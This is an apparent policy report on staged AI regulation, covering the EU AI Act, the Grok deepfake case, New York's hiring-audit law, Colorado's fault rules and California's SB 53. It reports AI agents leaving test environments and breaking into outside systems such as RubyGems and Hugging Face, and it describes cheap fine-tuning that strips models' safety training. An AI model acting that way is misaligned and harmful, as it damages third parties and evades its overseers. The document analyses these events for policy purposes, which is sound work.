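| Digital Services Act duties for the largest platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Grok is part of X or a related system |
| AI Act ban on "nudification" tools | No, legislators had not adopted it | No | Yes |

The first row is uncertain because the duty to reduce risk applies to "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice chapter that xAI signed focuses on four of these: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Signatories also agree to consider risks to fundamental rights, so the Commission might have argued that the chapter covered the images.

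The Digital Services Act was a better fit. It requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined the three yearly risk reports X had published by then. X did not assess Grok in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that X should have included the chatbot. The Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026.

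The order in which the duties took effect explains little of this case. Regulating downstream companies first would have brought forward the high-risk duties, but those do not cover general image tools. Under an earlier duty to mark AI-generated images, the pictures would have been labelled but not prevented. Musk also controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform, so it mattered less than usual which of them had duties first. The main causes were that the original AI Act did not ban such tools and that the platform rules were weakly enforced. The year in which the model duties applied but could not be enforced may have contributed a little. If the Commission had received its enforcement powers a year earlier, it could have demanded xAI's safety documents in January.

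### The ban and its first days

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the ban's conditions, which differ for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical changes. The second condition fits a general chatbot like Grok. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. Both rules took effect on the same day, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

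On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online there, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, adds that outsiders cannot verify the sites' safeguards. One day is too short to judge a ban, but in the week before it started, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

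The ban also divides the work between authorities. The AI Office would probably handle a repeat of the Grok case, because Grok runs inside one of the largest platforms, while national authorities must handle most of the small sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50, including 46 women, who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them.

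Shultz and colleagues want the EU to move regulation "upstream" by placing duties on the app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars that a nudification site needs to reach customers and collect money, rather than on model developers. A timetable that covers only developers and deployers leaves these companies out, whichever group is regulated first. The Commission has begun to put pressure on some of them by formally asking Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools.

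### Models that another firm has modified

A downstream developer can make a model riskier by weakening its safeguards or by raising its capabilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments on both. Researchers have cheaply undone the safety training of models while keeping most of their abilities. One team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and the service's checks did not catch this. Another team found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a firm that makes hiring tools could weaken them without knowing it.

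Firms can make a model more capable by teaching it to use tools such as a web browser, writing software that lets it act as an agent, or generating several answers and choosing the best. Williams and colleagues cite a study that compared the gains from such techniques with the gains from extra training compute. Most of the techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

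These results show changes in how models perform in tests. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible.

According to the paper, downstream developers are difficult to regulate directly because there are many of them, from individuals to multinational companies, and some intend harm. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A downstream developer may not know enough about the original model to recognise a risk it has added, and the upstream developer cannot foresee every change its customers might make. Heavy duties would also burden small firms most.

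Williams and colleagues weigh three responses:

- **Regulate downstream developers directly.** A law could make those likely to add serious risk test their modified models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents.
- **Make the upstream developer limit the risk.** It could have to build stronger safeguards or restrict what customers can change. Fewer firms would have duties, but developers might become too restrictive, and a regulator might have no way to step in if the safeguards failed.
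- **Add no new duties.** Governments could publish voluntary guidance and clarify when a downstream developer is liable for damage under existing law.

Their advice combines parts of all three. Governments should publish guidance, include the risks of modification in upstream duties, and prepare targeted downstream duties in case some firms can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order puts upstream duties first and sets no date for the downstream ones. A legislature that waits for proof of harm may wait too long, because such harm is hard to trace to a modification. Starting downstream is risky for a different reason, since a weak duty there can backfire by leading the upstream developer to do less safety work.

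### The EU's test for modifiers

In the EU, a firm that modifies a model can legally become a model developer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's computing power, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold in the Commission's rules. For most models, the firm's new duties, such as documenting the data it added, cover only the modification.

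Suppose a developer trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A firm that modifies the model becomes a model developer itself if the modification uses more than about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original computing power would use 10<sup>23</sup>, or 3% of that threshold. But the experiments suggest that such a change could remove the model's safeguards, or improve its results as much as several times more training would. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much risk a modification adds.

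If the modified model is part of a hiring tool, the AI Act's high-risk duties will eventually apply, so the delay comes from the order in which obligations take effect. For many other products, such as a coding assistant with weakened safeguards, no later stage of the Act will require the firm to test what it has changed. Changing the dates would not close that part of the gap, because it comes from the Act's scope.

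The gap is wider for openly released models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and alter. If the model is free and open-source, its developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for firms that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A hiring-tool firm that uses such a model may therefore gain little from regulating developers first. However, Williams and colleagues point out that the firm may be better able to find and fix the risks it has added because it has access to the weights.

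Open models also limit the reach of the nudification ban. Someone who turns an open image model into a nudification service is a provider and breaks the ban, but the original model's developer may not be in breach if the conversion needed significant technical changes. A person who makes the changes at home for private use is outside the AI Act, which does not count private users as deployers. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open models too, but other laws, including criminal law, may suit private users better.

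### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from several companies accessed outside systems during training or testing. OpenAI's agents entered RubyGems, a software distribution site, in May and broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic and Google each reported that a model had gained access to three outside organisations.

When OpenAI's agents did this, the EU's duties on model developers applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. One of these duties requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, but it had confirmed the incident only days before the Commission's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that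 an unenforced duty changes conduct.

Independent security researchers revealed OpenAI's part in the RubyGems incident in September, four months later. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

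OpenAI's duty to report depended on whether the incident was serious. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include those that cause deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and gathering public information, but it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

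### The exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

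Soares also interviewed Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who sees no consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers over models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product law, centered on when a company puts something on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political support.

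The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes tests that a company plans, and these agents reached real systems without permission. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. According to Stan, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, so the exemption could apply to one model and not the other.

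The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a duty that began only on release would not cover accidents during training. But if the lawyers are right, the Commission could withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market yet could not regulate the tests that revealed the danger. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that withdrawal is also limited because a company can announce that it has shut the model down and moved to another.

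Since August 2026 the Commission has at least been able to demand answers from developers. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to check such answers, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect.

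In these incidents, regulating model developers first was the better order. No deployer was involved, so if the EU had started with deployers, it might have had no right to a report from OpenAI. The gap came from the scope of the exemption, the unclear threshold for a serious incident, and the year without enforcement. That year was a timing choice, but it would have caused the same problem whichever firms were regulated first.

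### Incident reports along the supply chain

Firms that build on a model may not hear about incidents involving it. The developer must report incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but the AI Act does not explicitly require it to tell these firms. It must keep the documentation it gives them up to date, including the model's limitations, so it might have to disclose a weakness that an incident revealed, but not the incident itself.

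From December 2027, an employer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk hiring tool will have to tell the tool's provider and the national authority. The provider will also have to report serious incidents to the authority, but the Act does not explicitly require it to tell the model developer.

Suppose a developer updates its model in March 2027, and employers in three countries notice that their hiring tool has started to reject most applicants over 50. The AI Act does not require the employers to tell anyone. The AI Office supervises the model and national authorities will supervise the tool, but they might not learn of the problem. If the same thing happened in March 2028 with a tool that had just gone on sale, the employers would have to report it, but the AI Office and other firms that use the model might still hear nothing. The lack of reporting in 2027 results from the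 order in which obligations take effect, while the gap that remains in 2028 results from the law's scope.

### What other laws already cover

Other EU laws fill part of each gap. Data protection law covers the personal data that firms use to train or fine-tune models, and it limits important decisions that software makes alone. Discrimination law applies to employers whether or not they use AI. The new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It can make a firm that substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, which partly fills the gap for modified models.

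Each of these laws has limits. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property or lost data, but discrimination alone does not qualify, and a hacked company cannot claim under it. A manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control without its consent. Gori told Soares that with AI, this argument raises the question of whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent that.

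According to Shultz and colleagues, the rules on sexual deepfakes apply only after the harm has occurred, and victims have to find and report the images. Neither the Digital Services Act nor data protection law sets a fixed deadline for removal, while new rules in the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours. Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The case for enforcement is strong for Grok, because X already had a duty to assess its risks.

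Enforcing existing law would help less in hiring. Applicants already have a right to equal treatment, but they may have no easy way to find out that a hiring tool discriminated against them. The duties the EU has postponed would produce much of the evidence that a discrimination claim needs, such as test results and records of how the tool performed.

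## Who carries the work and the liability in the interim period?

A staged law can make a firm responsible for something that only its supplier understands. In the hiring example, an employer that must test its tool for bias may need data that the software firm has no duty to share. If the tool discriminates, the two firms may dispute who should pay.

### How burdens move between firms

Contracts are the most direct way to move a burden. A software firm can insist on an indemnity, a clause in which the employer promises to cover the firm's losses from discrimination claims. The employer then pays even if the firm's own scoring method caused the discrimination. A large employer can also shift work to the firm by refusing to buy a tool unless it comes with a bias test, while a small employer usually has to accept the firm's standard terms.

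A developer can also avoid responsibility through its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its product. Suppose a chatbot's policy forbids using it for hiring decisions, but an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. Colorado's SB 26-189, as enacted, excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its policy prohibits them. The employer's intention would probably bring its use of the chatbot back under the law, but the developer would probably not have to give the employer documentation or pay a share of any damages.

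The EU's AI Act has a similar provision among the duties that start in December 2027. A firm that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help that firm by giving it information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not use its system for high-risk purposes. A developer can therefore avoid a good deal of work by adding one sentence to its policy, whether or not it tries to enforce the rule.

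Burdens also shift between firms when one holds information that the other needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's rules on hiring tools don't specify how an auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect. An employer whose vendor refuses access has to rely on weaker evidence or change vendors.

### New York City's audit law

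New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies to have an independent auditor check their hiring and promotion tools for bias every year, and to tell applicants about the tools. The law places no duties on vendors, and according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, they can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

Wright and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024) that New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere, so its law has no later stage in which vendors' duties begin. The city's experience shows what happens when only employers, the downstream users, have duties, as they would during the first stage of a downstream-first law.

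In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

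The employers were a random sample from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, large internship providers, and firms the researchers already knew had published audits. Including the last group probably raised the count. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The 5% figure is not a compliance rate, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or does not use a tool the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

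### Missing information or too much discretion

Employers have wide discretion to decide that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same résumé screener and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

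Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audit results. The law sets no minimum score, but a poor published result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. They cite interviews in which several audit firms described clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

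A lack of information from vendors seems to explain less of the silence, because vendors often helped produce the audits that were published. Only 13 of the 18 published reports were distinct, since some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. In an earlier search, the researchers had also found five audits that vendors published without being required to. Some of the work therefore moved upstream from employers to vendors, probably because vendors wanted to keep their customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a weak downstream duty leads the upstream firm to do less. But the model is about safety work, and these vendors mainly supplied paperwork.

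Missing information did more damage to the quality of the audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, posted between July 2023 and November 2024. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of these companies would learn little from its report about how that company used its tool.

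The main measure in the audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, although most individual ratios were higher.

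Those ratios leave out applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and 83% of the audits had such applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledge is unrealistic. If the missing applicants instead resembled those whose details were known, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.8, which leaves many of the reassuring results in doubt.

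If New York had been able to regulate vendors first, the audits would probably have been better, because auditors would have had more data from each employer's own use of the tool. But the number of audits might not have risen much, because employers that had decided the law did not apply to them would have had no reason to read their vendors' documentation.

### Enforcement in New York

The city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law relied mainly on complaints and received few. New York State's comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had found one problem in its review of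 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

All 32 companies the city checked had published audits. Employers that published none were not checked, which gives employers another reason not to publish.

Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits the law requires, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. The comptroller thought the law allowed the department to look for violations proactively, whereas Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no power to do so.

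Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. If the number of published audits jumps in 2027 while the duties stay the same, that would suggest weak enforcement was a large part of why so few were published before.

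### What model developers must tell other firms in the EU

In the EU, a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's AI model has had a right to information about that model since August 2025, more than two years before the firm's own main duties start. The model's developer must give firms that integrate the model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. An annex to the AI Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, size and licence, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

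The minimum list of information that developers must give downstream firms is more useful for building a product than for testing it for bias. The list does not mention bias tests. Developers must document their methods for detecting bias in the training data, but only in the file they keep for the authorities. They may also protect trade secrets. A hiring-tool firm could receive everything on the list and still have to measure for itself how the model treats older applicants.

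Some firms will get the documentation late because the legacy exemption lets developers of older models wait until August 2027, only four months before the hiring duties begin. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but that requirement starts with the hiring duties in December 2027. Until then, a small software firm has a right to the minimum documentation and has to bargain for anything more.

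No one seems to have published data on how often the documentation arrives or whether firms can use it. The closest evidence is from one step further down the chain. In a literature review, Sharma and Molamohammadi found that employers often receive high-level summaries of their hiring tools instead of detailed documentation. They also argue that better documents alone would not be enough, because no single firm can see the whole system.

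Evidence on what this costs small firms is also weak. The Commission's cost figures are forecasts, and even a measured total would not show whether a burden had moved. To show that, a survey would have to separate the cost of a firm's own duties from the cost of replacing information that its supplier withheld.

### Colorado's rule on fault

Colorado's SB 26-189 includes rules on fault and indemnities that were absent from the state's 2024 act (Holland & Knight, 2026). If a rejected applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

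The act also voids any contract clause between the two firms that would protect one of them from paying for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the software firm 70% at fault and the employer 30%. Without Colorado's rule, an employer that had agreed to fully indemnify the software firm would pay the whole $100,000. Because the rule voids that agreement, the employer pays $30,000.

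Despite the ban on indemnities, a developer can enforce one if the employer used the tool for something the developer never intended and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Both firms can buy insurance. The developer can also raise its price to cover the expected cost of claims, so employers may indirectly pay part of that cost. The developer would still gain from making its tool less discriminatory, because it would keep more of the extra revenue if there were fewer claims.

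The documentation duties support the rule on fault. The developer must tell the employer about the tool's known limitations and harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, and any important updates. A developer that withholds information the employer needs for its notices to applicants must say so. Both firms must keep records for at least three years, which could help a court work out whether the tool or the employer's settings caused the harm.

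### Why liability may matter more than dates

A start date determines when a firm must do certain work, but a contract can make another firm pay if that work is done badly. In the EU's interim period, discrimination law already makes an employer liable for rejecting applicants unlawfully. The AI Act has no equivalent of Colorado's ban on indemnities, so the employer's contract and national law determine whether it can recover anything from the firm that supplied its hiring software. Swapping the dates of the AI Act's duties would not change that contract.

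A fault rule could also weaken the incentive behind the backfiring result. If the developer had to pay for its share of any harm, neglecting safety would cost it money even before its own duties began. This argument goes beyond Laufer and colleagues' model, which does not include liability for harm.

The rule is a poor substitute for the duties themselves. Few applicants will sue over a tool they do not know about, and a court cannot divide fault without evidence. Colorado's version covers only discrimination and leaves out most developers of general-purpose models. It also starts on the same day as the state's other duties, so Colorado will provide no evidence of how the rule works in an interim period. However, the court order suspending the attorney general's enforcement may not affect these claims, because applicants bring them themselves.

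### Cost has moved, but the effect on safety is unknown

New York provides the only good evidence of burdens shifting between parties under an AI law. Employers there are responsible for tools they cannot fully inspect, and vendors have taken on some of the auditing without being required to. Colorado's fault rule has not yet applied to any decision. The benefit of the EU's documentation is still mostly a prediction, as is the claim that model developers do less when only their customers have duties.

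No one has shown that any of these shifts made hiring fairer or less fair. The closest thing to evidence of changed conduct is one employer's reply to Wright and colleagues' survey, which said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants avoid any bias in those tools but may face biased recruiters instead, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

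## Do early obligations produce lessons that improve later ones?

Staging could still be worthwhile, even if a partial set of duties protects people poorly for a while, provided legislators learn from the early duties how to write the later ones. The early duties have to produce information relevant to the later ones. Someone has to collect that information, and it has to reach legislators while they can still change the later duties.

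Suppose employers had been required since 2025 to record whom their screening tools reject. Legislators could not use those records to improve the bias-testing rules for 2027 if the records stayed in each employer's files, or if the rules were already final. But keeping the rules open to change would give software firms less reason to prepare for them.

### Slower adoption while the risks are unknown

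*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the technology cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will happen, but it looks less likely with each year that passes without it.

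A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain today > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

Here *μ* is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss is the long-run cost of being stuck with the harmful technology. As *μ* falls, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest.

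In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting sectors could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. When the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, faster progress calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress speeds up adoption.

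Society learns slowly in this example. The belief falls only from 20% to about 18% over 28 months without a disaster, the length of the EU's interim period. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate whether one sector or every sector uses the technology. They defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

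### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that society has to use AI to find out whether it is harmful. His model has two periods, and the more society uses AI in the first, the more likely it is to find out before the second. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation and educational disruption as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

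Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each period, and the chance that it is harmful is 27%. Using it for one period loses 0.08 on average (1 − 0.27 × 4). But full use reveals whether it is harmful, and there is a 73% chance that society can safely continue and gain another 1, which brings the total expected value to 0.65. Learning therefore raises the chance of harm above which society should reject AI from 25% to 40%.

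More generally, if *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period, the cutoff is (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own proof.)

That calculation assumes society can stop using AI if it proves harmful. The table applies Gans's formulas to the same example and shows how much society should use AI in the first period. Both periods have equal weight, and the laboratory tests detect harm half the time.

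| How society learns | Can it undo adoption? | Best early use if the chance of harm is 20% | If it is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not learn | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 67% | 45% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

The two papers therefore differ mostly on how people discover harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests before sale work well for products such as drugs. He considers them weaker when AI interacts with human behaviour, because people respond in different ways and may change what they do over time. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help society learn, but leave that possibility to later research.

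### Staging duties is different from staging adoption

Both models are about how much AI society uses, not which firms have legal duties. Delaying a duty does not delay use of the technology, since employers in the EU can freely buy hiring tools both before and after December 2027. The interim period is therefore not the cautious rollout that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. To follow their advice, the EU would have to keep AI out of the most dangerous uses until the risk looked low enough.

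Early use could reveal which tools discriminate, so Gans's argument could justify the EU's approach, but only if somebody notices the harm. In an extension of the example's 27% case with reversible adoption, full early use stops being worthwhile if the chance of detecting harm falls below about 20%. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, and the AI Act does not yet require the employer to monitor the tool. The delay therefore allows widespread use before the duties that would help people learn from it take effect.

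The legacy exemption also makes AI adoption in the EU harder to undo. Even Gans would often recommend starting smaller when society cannot easily undo adoption.

Judging from these models, the best order of duties seems to depend on where the harm becomes visible. Developers can test for some dangerous capabilities before release, such as helping someone build a weapon, so an early duty to test can produce useful information. In hiring, employers are better placed than developers to see who is denied an interview. Legislators who want to learn about hiring should start by requiring employers to monitor and report, even if stricter requirements come later.

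### Starting with disclosure by large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of rules for the most advanced AI, at least for now. They are unsure how strict the rules should eventually be, but think some disclosure duties are justified.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for starting with developers because some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training, and users have little ability to detect them. The duties should not depend on whether a developer has found something dangerous, because a developer could then avoid them by not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research (for example, $1 billion a year). Such a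 company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests it used to look for them.

A reporting requirement would be a sensible first step before further rules on the same developers. For example, if several companies reported that their models could evade monitoring, legislators could better judge whether to require outside audits.

Legislators would learn much less about hiring or credit from developers' disclosures. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. They also observe that safety often depends on the system around a model, which in hiring includes the software firm's instructions and the employer's settings. A developer could therefore disclose all its own test results honestly and still miss the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found.

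Another reason to wait on downstream rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, is that rules about how to use AI can lock in today's assumptions and prevent useful experiments. This is a reasonable objection to detailed impact assessments but a weak one to incident reports, which require few assumptions about the right way to use AI.

### What the EU can learn before 2027

Drafters finished the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice before the model duties began, so they could not learn from how those duties worked. They did revise the Code before it was final. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates its three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The third left out performance indicators, sharpened the reporting commitments and included a standard form for documenting models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose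 AI Code of Practice*.

Experience with the Code could shape its next version. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review would be due by July 2027 if the two years run from publication. Signatories will then be invited to sign the update, and can withdraw at any time. In February 2026 the Office also announced a taskforce of signatories to help it apply the Code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

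In *From Code to Compliance*, the think tank interface expects the Code to produce evidence for later rules only if the AI Office builds its capacity and finds a way to keep the Code current. The year without enforcement probably slowed this.

The 2024 Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029. The Commission's May 2026 review of the bans was inconclusive. The 2029 report will come after the high-risk duties have started, so it can inform only later revisions of them.

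Regulatory sandboxes could provide earlier lessons, because a firm and its regulator can find out together where the rules are unclear before penalties apply. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the same word for something else, a policy that lets only the less dangerous sectors adopt a technology at first.)

The EU postponed both its national sandboxes and its hiring duties, but it postponed the duties for longer. The sandboxes should now be ready four months before the duties start, instead of on the same day. Four months may be enough to discover that a form is ambiguous, but it is hardly enough to test a hiring tool, study the results and rewrite a requirement. The amendment also creates an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller firms, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

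Firms also have to be willing to join a sandbox. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) reports that companies fear a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other EU laws, such as the rules on medical devices. The paper also attributes their hesitation to a lack of success stories. If only firms confident of complying joined, regulators would get a misleading picture of how hard the rules are to follow.

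### California's summaries and the audits it dropped

California has one of the clearest arrangements for learning from an AI law. Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must send legislators and the governor a summary each year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law each year, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*.

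The first summary may contain very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. It would have required reports of any theft of a model's weights, and a legislative committee proposed also requiring a report the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. By September, legislators had limited reports of stolen weights to cases that caused death or injury and had dropped the threshold reports. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes these and other changes as a response to opposition.

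If an AI agent broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report it only if the damage were enormous or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A summary that lists no incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Outsiders could also check little, because under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the summary will be anonymous and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

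The summary will also arrive on the day California's rules on automated decisions take effect, so it could not influence their first version even if it covered hiring.

The July version of SB 53 used staging to build auditing capacity instead. It would have required large developers to get yearly independent audits from 2030, and the committee called the wait a "four-year runway" for the auditing market. Commenters on the policy report behind the bill had warned of too few mature evaluators, a lack of standards and poor access to the models. A firm date could have addressed the first problem, because auditors would have known that customers were coming and had a reason to hire and train people.

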